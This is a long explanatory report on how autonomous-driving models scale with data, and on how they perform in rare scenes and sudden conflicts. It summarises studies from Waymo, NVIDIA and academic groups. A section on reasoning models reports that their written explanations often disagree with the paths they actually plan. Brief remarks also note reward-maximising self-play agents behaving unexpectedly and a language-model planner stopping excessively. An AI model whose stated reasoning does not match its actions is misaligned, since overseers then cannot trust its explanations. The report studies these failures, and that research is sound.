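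Baniodeh and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why driving models need so much data. Most driving is uneventful, such as going straight, so a model has to process a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. Driving may also depend less than language on stored knowledge and more on spatial reasoning, which would need fewer parameters. The first hypothesis fits the argument that rare scenes get lost among ordinary ones, but the researchers didn't test either.

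Recordings of other people's driving can make up for some of the shortage. A model trained only on the movements of road users around Waymo's cars still learned to predict how Waymo's cars would move. Ten miles of this observed driving helped the model as much as two to three miles of Waymo's own driving. However, Waymo's cars recorded all the observations, so they cover the same streets and conditions as the cars' own driving.

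These datasets are smaller than claims about fleet experience might suggest. NVIDIA's covers about 250,000 miles, less than a third of what an American drives in a lifetime. Zheng and colleagues' dataset covers roughly one lifetime of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, and Waymo's 5.6 million miles equal about seven lifetimes. Any prediction about models trained on hundreds of lifetimes of driving is an extrapolation from these results.

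### Choosing data instead of adding it

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether selecting which data to train on works better than adding more of it. They sorted the recordings into 23 types of scene and picked two in which the model did badly. Judging by the labels, one involves changing lanes to leave for a side road and the other joining a highway from a side road. They added examples of both types in two steps while keeping the total amount of training data constant.

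| Type of scene | Number of examples | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes for a side road | 4,972, then 7,218, then 21,836 | 0.788, then 0.711, then 0.529 |
| Joining a highway | 643, then 1,485, then 2,569 | 0.786, then 0.653, then 0.593 |

The first step increased the data by 45 percent for the first type and 131 percent for the second, although the paper calls it a doubling. This reduced the error by 9.7 and 16.9 percent, respectively. After the second step, the error was about a third lower for the first type and a quarter lower for the second.

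According to the general scaling law, reducing the error by a quarter would take about 4.5 times as much data, which means adding about 7 million recordings to the 2 million in this experiment. For joining a highway, about 1,900 well-chosen recordings achieved the same reduction. Each wasn't necessarily more instructive than a similar recording in a larger dataset, since 4.5 times as much data would also contain 4.5 times as many examples of joining a highway. Choosing recordings this way takes less data because it leaves out the millions of others. This supports searching a fleet's records for unusual events rather than training on everything.

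However, both types of scene are more common than the rare situations this report is about. If the dataset resembles normal driving, 643 examples in 2 million recordings mean that a driver joins a highway this way about once every 23 hours of driving, or every few weeks for most people. Waymo's fleet would have only about 27 recordings of a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles, and this experiment doesn't show whether so few would be enough.

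In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing new situations. They removed all scenes of steering around an obstacle at highway speed or waiting in a queue to turn from the training data, then tested the model on those scenes. With 50,000 training recordings, the model's error was clearly larger than in similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and the model did better in the highway obstacle scenes than in some of the familiar ones.

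The researchers attribute this to the model combining two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed. This is evidence that more data helps with combinations missing from the records, and it suggests that counting every unseen type as a gap is too pessimistic. But both skills were common in training, and the correct response to the combination was simply to use both. The test was also open-loop, so the model never had to complete the manoeuvre.

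### When the model has to drive

In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator and must deal with the results of its own decisions. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes in three dimensions, so that the simulated cameras show the view from wherever the model takes the car. They scored safety, comfort, rule-following, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data, and rule-following improved unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but their gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. The researchers suspect that once a model follows human paths closely, following them slightly more closely rarely affects safety.

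The driving of NVIDIA's models stopped improving much sooner. Naumann and colleagues tested them on simulated highways with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. The average distance a car drove before leaving the road rose until the models had trained on 256 hours of driving, then stayed at about one kilometre. Neither enlarging the planning part of the network nor making the training images resemble the simulator's helped. The open-loop error kept falling over the same range of data.

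*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in an imitation model that received simpler inputs, a map and the positions of surrounding vehicles, instead of images. The model was trained on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. With more data, it collided less, left the road less often and made more progress towards its destination in simulation, but these gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or only 50 hours.

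Waymo found no such early limit. Baniodeh and colleagues gave each model the same short additional training in following a route, then let it drive through 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others reacted to the car. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As the researchers increased computing power, model size and data together, the number of failures fell along a curve similar to the one for prediction error.

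Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents this as the first sign that more data and computing power can improve driving on real roads, and says developers can "begin to know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance. But the technical report cautions that the experiments covered too narrow a range of computing power to establish a power law for closed-loop driving.

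| Experiment | What the model receives | What the test measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Camera images and lidar | Five scores, including safety | Safety gains slow after 1,500 to 5,000 hours |
| Naumann and colleagues | Images from one camera | Distance before leaving the road | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Jeon and colleagues | Vehicle positions and a map | Collisions, leaving the road, progress | Levels off after about 50 hours |
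| Baniodeh and colleagues | Road users, road lines and traffic lights | Collisions, or progress unlike the human driver's | Failures fall as model, data and computing power grow |

Several differences could explain why only Waymo saw continued gains. Simulated images never look quite like real ones, which puts camera-based models at a disadvantage, while a list of vehicle positions has the same format in a simulator as on the road. But the type of input can't be the whole explanation, because Jeon and colleagues also used vehicle positions and still found a limit.

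The choice of measure probably matters more. Two of Waymo's three kinds of failure are making more progress than the human driver and making less, and a model trained to imitate people will get better at matching their progress. In Zheng and colleagues' test, efficiency and navigation also kept improving while gains in safety slowed. Waymo's researchers count all three kinds of failure together, so the total could fall even if the number of collisions hardly changed. Waiting longer than the human did would count as a failure even if the car had a good reason.

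Waymo's dataset is also about 55 times as large as NVIDIA's, and the researchers enlarged the model along with the data. This avoids the limit a small network imposes, but it means the closed-loop result doesn't show how much of the gain came from data.

The number of paths a planner generates also matters. Many planners produce a single path, while others generate a range of possible paths and choose among them. If half the drivers in the recordings passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the single path with the smallest average error may run straight into it. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared the two approaches on the same data. In closed-loop tests, the single-path planner's gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes. A diffusion planner, which generates paths by gradually refining random noise, did worse with little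 data but kept improving up to the largest dataset. NVIDIA's model produced a single path, whereas Waymo's generated 128 at every step and chose one.

Baniodeh and colleagues offer another explanation for the contrast, pointing out that many earlier studies compared models with different designs, so other differences could have hidden the effect of scale. That doesn't explain Zheng's and Naumann's results, because both teams varied the amount of data while keeping the design fixed. Later papers sometimes make the findings sound more consistent than they are. For example, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) says that NVIDIA's study found steady gains in both kinds of test, although NVIDIA's researchers reported a plateau in closed-loop driving.

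### Errors that experts never make

Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to a basic weakness of imitation. A model that learns only from good drivers trains on thousands of hours of driving in the middle of the lane and almost no examples of a car steering back after two wheels have gone onto the verge. If it drifts towards the verge, it enters a situation it has hardly trained for, and its next error is likely to be larger. Engineers call this covariate shift because the situations the model encounters are distributed differently from those in its training data.

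An open-loop test can't reveal this problem, since it puts the car back on the human driver's path before every prediction. Suppose a model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a serious error at each of $T$ steps. In an open-loop test, it makes $\varepsilon T$ errors on average. If it can't recover from an error when it is really driving, every later step goes wrong as well, and the expected number of wrong steps is about

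$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2},$$

provided that $\varepsilon T$ is small. With one error in 10,000 steps and a 30-second drive of 300 steps, this gives 4.5 wrong steps instead of 0.03. The example is simplified, because real models recover from many small errors, but it shows how a model can look excellent on recordings and still leave the road after a kilometre.

More human driving reduces $\varepsilon$ but adds few examples of recovery. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding more with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model drives in a simulator until it gets into difficulty, a program calculates a path back to the centre of the lane, and this correction becomes a training example. The model then learns from situations caused by its own errors, which depend on the model rather than on the amount of human driving.

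Recordings also show a model what drivers did, but not why. A recorded car may stop because of a red light, but the model could instead link stopping to the brake lights of the car ahead. Zheng and colleagues give this kind of confusion as a reason for the uneven results on traffic rules. Jeon and colleagues found a related problem when they removed all the other vehicles from their simulated scenes. The models left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should have become easier. They had apparently come to rely on other vehicles as cues for where to drive. Training on more scenes reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

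### Learning by practice

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from practice instead of examples. It drives in a simulator, where it receives a reward for progress and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The training program then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. During training, the model makes mistakes that experts avoid, and learns from them.

Jeon and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning to compare it with the imitation model. After training on 1,000 scenes, it made more progress than the imitation model, and after 10,000 it covered 99 percent of the distance to its destinations. It also collided and left the road far less often. The 10,000 scenes came from only 25 hours of recordings, but the model could drive through each scene repeatedly, with different results, so it got far more than 25 hours of driving practice. The comparison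 also favours reinforcement learning because the test resembled that model's training.

The researchers then examined whether the models anticipated danger. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to test whether the positions of nearby vehicles one to four seconds later could be read from the networks' internal signals. With more data, both models became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those that were moving away.

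In drives that ended in a collision, the signal for the area near the car became strong only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, although there were few collisions to analyse. These drives can't show how often the models detected danger early, because early detection would often have prevented the collision. They do suggest that the remaining collisions happen because information about the other vehicle arrives too late to be useful. When the researchers altered the internal predictions in three models, the planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases, sometimes to avoid a conflict. Better predictions could therefore prevent some of these collisions.

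In self-play, copies of the same model drive all the cars in the simulator. As the model improves, the other cars drive better too, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing new exercises. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, which Apple researchers presented in 2025. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), its cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres on average between collisions or departures from the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives American drivers' rates as one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres nationally and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

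The figure for GIGAFLOW isn't comparable with those for people, because the other cars in its test were driven by the same model. Identical drivers can easily predict one another, which is an advantage in self-play, but a car on a public road has to deal with people who have learned to drive differently. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this gap one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since a model that only maximises its reward may behave in ways that people don't expect. It adds a reward for driving like a person, taken from a separate model of human behaviour. Another limit, according to *TerraZero* (2026), is that GIGAFLOW trained entirely on artificial maps, with vehicles that all responded to the controls in the same way.

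*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes other researchers' attempt to reproduce the result with public software, with the long-term aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Their models have so far not performed as well as GIGAFLOW's.

GIGAFLOW's form of self-play also leaves out perception, because its simulator supplies the positions of other vehicles directly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the approach to models that drive from camera images, using a version of the DAgger method that NVIDIA's researchers had recommended. Performance kept improving with more simulated experience. After an adjustment to the perception part of the network, the models also did well on benchmarks with real-world images. These results are better evidence than a score in the training simulator, but the benchmarks don't test the models in real traffic.

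### Making rare scenes to order

Developers can also create scenes that their cars have rarely or never encountered. *SimScale* (2025) does this by rendering camera views of simulated driving from 3D reconstructions. It presents the method as an alternative to collecting more real driving data, which is expensive and brings diminishing gains. In 2026, Waymo introduced a world model, a network that generates artificial driving scenes, to simulate rare events.

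Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Replaying a recording of this isn't enough, because the other vehicles would carry on as before even if the simulated car braked or swerved. In a closed-loop simulation, they react to the car, so the model can try different responses and learn from the outcomes.

This method works well for sudden conflicts because a program can easily detect a collision. Useful examples are harder to generate when the right response depends on what a scene means. A generator may produce a convincing police officer directing traffic at a crash site, but the simulated car learns the right response only if the program that assigns the reward can interpret the officer's signals. If the generator gets those signals wrong, the model will learn the error. Generated scenes are therefore most useful for rare events that developers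 already understand.

Waymo maintains that there is "no substitute" for driving without a human in the car. In its experience, such driving reveals new situations that simulations or human supervisors may unintentionally mask. The company gives no figure for how much its simulated miles reduce failures on real roads. That figure can't be worked out from its crash record either, because the cars' software has learned from both real and simulated driving.

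## Tests of learned perception and planning on unusual scenes

If a roll of carpet falls off a truck and lands across a lane, a driving system has to detect it, estimate whether it is moving and choose a path around it. An unfamiliar object can cause an error at any of these steps.

Most object detectors assign everything they find to one of a fixed list of classes, such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) explains that they have no explicit way of handling anything else, including road debris, fallen cargo and temporary construction materials. They may report the carpet as the known class it most resembles, or treat it as background and report nothing.

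The detector's confidence doesn't reliably reveal the mistake. Many classifiers calculate a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and convert these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the raw scores for vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian are 5, 1 and 0, the probability of a vehicle is 98 percent. Raw scores of −5, −9 and −10 give the same result, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A high probability therefore means that one class fits much better than the others, even if none fits well. Engineers can set a minimum raw score, but then the detector may discard the carpet.

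A tracker links detections of an object across successive images, and the system uses that history to calculate the object's speed and direction. If the detector reports a vehicle in one image, nothing in the next and a pedestrian in the third, the tracker may start a new object each time. Suppose the system takes ten images a second and needs five in a row to estimate speed. At 40 miles an hour, the car travels about nine metres in that half-second, and each interruption restarts the count. The delay matters much more for an escaped horse than for a carpet in the road, because the horse can move.

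A planner can fail even when perception works. Imitation training teaches it to do what drivers usually did, which was to carry on as before. The planner in *MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) receives camera images, the car's motion over the past four seconds and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. Replacing the images with blank ones raised its average error over the next five seconds only from 3.349 to 3.351 metres. The planner was extending the car's recent motion and making almost no use of the images, although all its driving data came from unusual scenes.

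Keskar and colleagues blame the way their network combined images with motion data, so other designs may avoid the problem. But Wagner, Taş and colleagues also found it in two small models made for robotics, which often copied the car's past path into their plans (*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, 2026).

### Objects outside the known classes

An early benchmark, *CODA* (2022), collects unusual objects from three public datasets of real driving. Detectors did 30 to 50 percent worse on it than on ordinary driving datasets, and the best reached a mean average recall of only 12.8 percent. Mean average recall is the share of objects a detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how precisely it locates them.

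Unfamiliar objects are still difficult for public models. In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) inserted 3D models of about 670 objects from outside the dataset's known classes into real Waymo recordings, matching the lighting and hiding each object behind anything in front of it. Earlier driving benchmarks in their comparison contain at most 250 such objects. A model has to outline each object and track it over time and across the car's five cameras. Mohan and colleagues tested representative methods and found substantial weaknesses in both tasks.

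All the inserted objects stand still, which makes them easier to track than an animal would be, but some may look artificial, and other road users occasionally drive or walk through them. The main tests also rely on cameras. Lidar helps detect unfamiliar objects because a laser beam bounces off a carpet whether or not the software has a class for carpets. A car with lidar can avoid an obstacle it can't identify, but it still has to judge whether the obstacle is a plastic bag or a block of concrete, and whether it is about to move.

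Darkness, rain and snow also make familiar objects hard to recognise. KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 unusual scenes by Wagner and colleagues, includes night driving and bad weather, and the simulated benchmark Bench2Drive includes fog and darkness. The overall scores on both combine results from these conditions with results from road closures, accidents and other difficulties, so they don't show how much poor visibility alone lowers performance.

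### Planning in rare scenes

Wagner and colleagues argue that perception has improved so much that the main difficulty is now deciding what to do in rare situations. The results for unfamiliar objects suggest that they are too optimistic about perception, at least for public models, but recent tests of planning support what they say about the difficulty of deciding what to do.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo selected 4,021 twenty-second recordings for its dataset of rare scenes. Waymo used rules and a language model to search driving logs for situations such as construction zones, debris and special vehicles, and people then reviewed the results. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search picked out 6,888 miles. Reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, which is 0.03 percent of the miles in the logs, or about one in 3,000. Waymo's website,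 as quoted by Keskar and colleagues, gave 0.003 percent, but the mileage in *WOD-E2E*, the later paper, supports 0.03 percent.

If ordinary driving resembles these logs, an average American driver covers more than four miles of such scenes a year, or about two scenes a month if each lasts 20 seconds at 30 miles an hour. Individual scenes in the dataset may be very strange, but as a group they are much more common than situations a driver seldom or never meets. A model that does badly on them probably isn't ready for rarer situations, and even one that does well may fail in those.

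To score the models, Waymo had experts rate three possible five-second paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A model's plan gets the rating of the nearest path if it stays close enough. At normal speeds, this means within one metre to the side and four metres forwards or backwards after three seconds. Further away, the score drops quickly but never falls below 4. A plan unlike any of the three paths can therefore score higher than one that matches a path the experts rated 2.

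The table combines scores on Waymo's hidden test set from Keskar and colleagues and *FROST-Drive* (2026).

| Model | Rater score | Average distance from the recorded path over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MTR-VP with blank images | 7.34 | 3.35 m |
| MTR-VP | 7.34 | 3.35 m |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.53 | 3.02 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 m |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 m |
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.65 m |

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports the best published score, 8.135 out of 10, just ahead of 8.079 for the next model. The top score is only 0.8 points higher than that of a planner given blank images, which scored 7.38 even in the scenes with debris on the road. Apparently, continuing the car's recent motion is often close to a path that the experts accepted, so most of the score doesn't depend on understanding what is unusual about the scene.

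KITScenes LongTail uses a wider scale, from 0 to 10. A plan that resembles the expert driver's path scores 10, one at the wrong speed scores 7, and a reasonable one that ignores the route instruction scores 4. A plan that leaves the road without crashing scores 1, and one that crashes scores 0. Jerky or winding plans lose up to two points. The best model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06 with a median of 3.5, so at least half of its plans scored below the 4 points given to a reasonable plan that ignores the instruction.

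Wagner and colleagues conclude that models that write out their reasoning before planning handle rare scenes better than those that don't. Three of the four reasoning models they compared scored between 3.91 and 5.06, higher than the older planners UniAD (3.29) and DMAD (3.52), but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13. The models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the higher scores.

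*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), produced with the driving company Motional, provides a more controlled test. A language model rated the difficulty of recorded scenes, and experts then checked the harder ones and confirmed 82 percent. Scenes with a strange object qualified only if they also changed how the car drove, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This process produced 20,000 clips from several American cities.

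The dataset's planning score, averaged over all test clips and multiplied by 100, is

$$s_{\text{collision}} \times s_{\text{road}} \times (0.3\,s_{\text{progress}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{human}}).$$

The first two factors measure whether the plan avoids at-fault collisions and stays on the drivable surface. Because they multiply everything else, good progress can't make up for a crash. The last term measures how closely the plan resembles the recorded drive.

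Huang and colleagues' own planner scored 64.98 when they trained it only on recorded paths, and 73.09 when they added written explanations for the same clips. The explanations covered distances and movements, the reasons for the driver's decision and the risks of alternatives. However, producing an explanation while planning didn't help. A version that explained its plans scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan, while a similar version that planned directly scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds.

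The dataset also gives a rough measure of how much performance drops from ordinary to rare scenes. A version of the planner trained on NAVSIM, a dataset of mostly ordinary driving, scored 52.63, about 12 points less than the version trained on rare scenes without explanations. Part of the difference may arise because the two datasets use different sensors.

All three of these tests are open-loop. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a closed-loop test called SemanticPlan in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They added people and vehicles to more than 230 scenes based on real recordings and had a language model control them. For example, a person might get out of a car or pick something up from the road. The planners had trained on ordinary driving and received the positions of other road users directly, so perception errors can't explain their failures. The overall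 score rewards progress and falls to zero if the car causes a collision.

| Planner | Type | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM Hybrid | Rules with a learned part | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM Closed | Rules | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO | Learned | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| IDM | Simple car-following rules | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 0.861 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
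| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |

The planner that used only rules and a map did better than every mainly learned one. Diffusion Planner made the most progress but had one of the lowest safety scores, as we would expect if it drove the way it does in ordinary traffic. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues recorded the added road users' movements once and replayed them for every planner. The simulated people therefore couldn't step aside, as real people often would, so the scores may exaggerate the danger.

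### When a model's explanation and its path disagree

A written explanation could help engineers check whether a car has understood an unusual scene, but only if the car acts on it. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, a model writes that the right side of its lane is closed and that it will slow down and steer slightly left, but then plans a path straight ahead at the same speed.

Researchers tested how often explanations and planned paths disagree in ten models that generate an explanation before planning. A small classifier identified four steering and acceleration actions in each explanation, and a program worked out the corresponding actions from the planned path. All four matched in 3 percent of scenes for the worst model and 50 percent for the best. This criterion is strict because one mismatch counts as a failure. On average, individual actions matched 50 to 77 percent of the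 time, depending on the model.

In most models, the explanation was usually better than the path when the two disagreed. Wagner and colleagues used a simple program to turn the stated actions into a new path, which raised the average scores of eight models by up to 1.34 points. They describe these models as good planners that fail at the last step, turning a sensible decision into movement. The two exceptions were Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, the best planners in the test. Their scores fell by almost 0.4 points when the program followed their explanations, which suggests that their original paths were often better.

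The explanations had little influence on the paths. Removing them changed the scores of the four driving models by less than 0.2 points, and three of the four improved slightly. Even making the Alpamayo models' explanations nonsensical worsened their paths only moderately. The networks probably plan mainly from the images and produce the text alongside the paths.

Some of the mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes, although it was reliable when the researchers tested it on reworded descriptions of the same actions. The written text may also not match what happens inside the network. Still, an explanation that correctly describes a blocked lane is weak evidence that the car will steer around it.

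### What vision-language models add

The general knowledge in vision-language models should help most where driving data is scarce. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide a before-and-after comparison in *SteerVLA*. They started from the design of SimLingo, a driving model that already contains a small vision-language model, and added a second one to interpret the scene. The second model sends instructions, such as "slow down and move slightly right", to the model that plans the path.

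SimLingo had a driving score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive's 220 simulated scenarios. Adding the second model raised the score to 88.81, and training with more detailed instructions and explanations raised it to 90.71. The complete system beat SimLingo by 8.04 points in 11 unusual scenarios, including construction zones and blocked intersections. This larger gain supports the idea that general knowledge is most useful in rare situations, although the training scenes came from the same simulator as the test.

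The system takes 2.51 seconds to make each decision, and a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 34 metres in that time. The simulator pauses during each decision, but a real car would need a much faster version of the system, or a separate part for quick reactions like the one in Waymo's design.

Language models are also poor at judging distances and movement. In a test by Huang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69 percent of multiple-choice questions about the geometry of driving scenes, but its predictions of where objects would move over the next five seconds were off by an average of 38 metres. Special training cut the error of one other model from 139 to 20 metres and of another from 426 to 16 metres, which is still several car lengths.

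In SemanticPlan, Gu and colleagues added a language model to the simple planner IDM for scenes where the car had to, for example, follow a police officer's instructions or decide whether to honk. The overall score rose only from 0.353 to 0.389. When they also let the language model order a stop, the penalty for entering places the car should have avoided fell from 0.561 to 0.146. But the car stopped so often that its progress dropped by a third and its overall score fell to 0.309. Such caution would reduce crashes in rare situations but leave more cars blocking the road.

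### Distance from the recorded path

Most of the experiments on training with more data measure how far a plan is from the recorded path, which can be badly misleading in an unusual scene. If the recorded driver passed the carpet on the left, a plan that passes it safely on the right may be three metres off, while one that is only a metre off may hit it. Xu and colleagues say they used expert ratings partly because more than one path can be acceptable. They also point out that automatic safety scores require the positions of all obstacles, which are hard to define for something like a flock of birds, and that these scores are often lowered when a car leaves the road to avoid an accident.

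Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested whether a plan's distance from the recorded path is a good measure of safety, using 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset. Annotators compared each plan with the recorded path and judged whether it added a threat. Of the three planners tested, Poutine stayed closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 2.44 metres, but added a threat in 65 percent of scenes. RAP had the largest average error, 2.62 metres, but added a threat in the fewest scenes, 51 percent.

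Path error is still useful for comparing plans from the same planner, because larger errors tended to go with more threats, but it was unreliable for comparing different planners. Waymo's rater score didn't reliably identify threats either, since 40 percent of the highest-scoring plans added one.

Sun and colleagues asked annotators to mark every plausible threat, and their 32 categories include poor-quality driving as well as danger, so these percentages don't mean that the cars would crash in half of all rare scenes. Between 28 and 33 percent of plans had a problem with driving quality, while 9 to 17 percent had one related to collisions. The judgements were also partly subjective. The three researchers who labelled the scenes agreed on 79 percent of them, and annotators from outside the project were less consistent.

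### Comparing the models with people

Sun and colleagues see a large gap between the planners and human driving, but their method can't measure its size. It counts only threats that the recorded driver didn't create, so that driver has a perfect score by definition. KITScenes LongTail likewise gives its highest marks for resembling an expert's path, and nuReasoning gives half the weight in its last factor to similarity with the recorded drive. Scores like these can't show that a model drives better than a person.

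Waymo's dataset uses human ratings, which show what kind of driving people approve of but not how often they would manage it themselves. In SemanticPlan, Gu and colleagues compare planners only with one another.

An automatic score that ranks people and machines on the same scale may reward the wrong behavior. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports that the drivers in a large set of recordings averaged 94.92 out of 100 on NAVSIM's planning score. In 61 percent of scenes, a computer-generated path scored higher than the human one. But of the roughly 45,000 human paths that scored below 95, more than 99 percent lost weighted points only for making less progress. A planner could outscore these drivers just by going further in the same few seconds, even if the drivers had slowed down for a good reason.

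To compare people and models properly, researchers would have to put many ordinary drivers in the same simulated scenes as the models and count how often each group failed. A recording shows what one driver did, so researchers can't tell from it whether one in a hundred others would have crashed. Without such a test, the low scores show that public models have serious weaknesses in unusual scenes, but not that people would do better in all of them.

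The scores don't directly apply to commercial fleets either. Most of the models plan from cameras alone, while a Waymo car also has other sensors, path checks and remote staff to support it. Researchers trained some of the models on only a few thousand scenes, and they ran Alpamayo with camera arrangements it hadn't trained on. Some recordings in Waymo's dataset come from its automated driving, so Waymo's system may have driven some of the "human" paths that the public planners failed to match in Sun and colleagues' comparison.

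## Reactions to sudden conflicts compared with an attentive human driver

One argument for self-driving systems is that they react consistently, while people often drive badly for avoidable reasons. About 30 percent of the people killed on American roads in 2023 died in crashes involving a drunk driver, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Speeding played a part in 29 percent of deaths, distraction in 8 percent and drowsiness in just under 2 percent. These shares overlap, because drunk drivers often speed too. The figures for distraction and drowsiness are probably too low, because police have no equivalent of the alcohol breath test for either.

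In an NHTSA survey of more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007, investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events before it. In 94 percent of cases, that was something a driver did or failed to do. Advocates of self-driving cars often cite this figure as the share of crashes caused by human error, but NHTSA warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash. If a driver brakes too late on an unlit bend, the critical reason is the late braking, although a street lamp might also have prevented the crash.

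The 94 percent also includes errors of judgement, such as misreading what another driver will do, and a machine can make those too. In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, analysed the same survey. They estimated that cars with better perception than people, and no risk of incapacitation, would avoid only about a third of the crashes. To prevent most of the others, the cars would also have to choose safer speeds and manoeuvres than people do.

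In a sudden conflict, whether a machine beats a sober driver who is watching the road depends on how fast such a driver reacts.

### How an attentive driver reacts

Engineers have traditionally assumed that drivers have a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds to brake lights. But in four simulator experiments in which the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, the average reaction time ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. People responded fastest when the vehicle ahead was close and braking hard, because they could tell almost at once that they had to act.

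Waymo's researchers model a driver's reaction to a sudden conflict as a change in what the driver expects. Someone following another car assumes that it will keep going. Brake lights on an otherwise empty road are surprising, and so is the rapid growth of the car's image as the gap closes. This evidence against the assumption adds up until it reaches a threshold, and then the driver brakes or swerves. A lower threshold reduces the risk of reacting too late, but it sometimes makes the driver brake for nothing.

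To apply the model, people watch a video of the conflict and mark two moments. The first is when surprising evidence appears, and the second is when the danger has become unmistakable. For a vehicle ahead, the second moment comes when its apparent width grows by 0.05 radians (about three degrees) per second. The time between the two moments is the ramp-up time $R$. The researchers fitted a line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a study in which more than 3,000 American volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. They left out drivers who had looked away or were impaired. In seconds, the result was

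$$\text{response time} = 0.63 + 0.47\,R.$$

The response time runs from the first surprising evidence until the car starts to slow, so it includes the time taken to move the foot to the brake. The line explains only about 30 percent of the variation between the 36 events, so even attentive drivers differ a lot in similar conflicts. It predicted the averages in the four simulator experiments better, explaining 62 percent of the variation.

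Waymo's reference driver, the unimpaired person who is always watching the conflict, uses a response time from a model of this kind. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company fitted separate versions of the model for many types of conflict. The reference driver always responds in the predicted time, whereas real people's response times vary. Its braking then builds over about 0.3 seconds to a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared, a value taken from human crashes and near-crashes. It can also swerve to either side while braking.

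### One conflict, second by second

Suppose two cars are travelling at 45 mph, 30 metres apart, and the one in front suddenly brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the front car is 1.8 metres wide, its image reaches the threshold rate of growth after 1.85 seconds, so the formula gives a response time of 1.5 seconds.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front car's brake lights come on |
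| 1.0 s | The front car has slowed to 32 mph and the gap is 27 metres, but the car behind is still doing 45 mph |
| 1.5 s | The gap is 23 metres and the reference driver starts to brake |
| 1.8 s | The reference driver is braking at full force |
| 3.4 s | The front car stops |
| 4.1 s | The reference driver stops between six and seven metres behind it |

A self-driving system that starts to brake half a second before an attentive human driver stops ten metres further back, but the attentive driver also avoids the crash. A driver who starts to brake a third of a second later than the attentive driver just touches the car in front. A driver who is looking at a phone and starts a full second later hits it at about 33 mph.

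In this example, constant attention prevents the crash, and a faster reaction only leaves more room. Faster reactions matter more when even an attentive person has too little time to avoid a crash.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler, re-run in simulation

Waymo used fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where it first offered driverless rides, to test how its system would handle real emergencies. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated 72 of the city's 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017, replacing one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and vehicle data, without knowing who would use the results or why. Waymo staff ran the simulations and wrote the paper.

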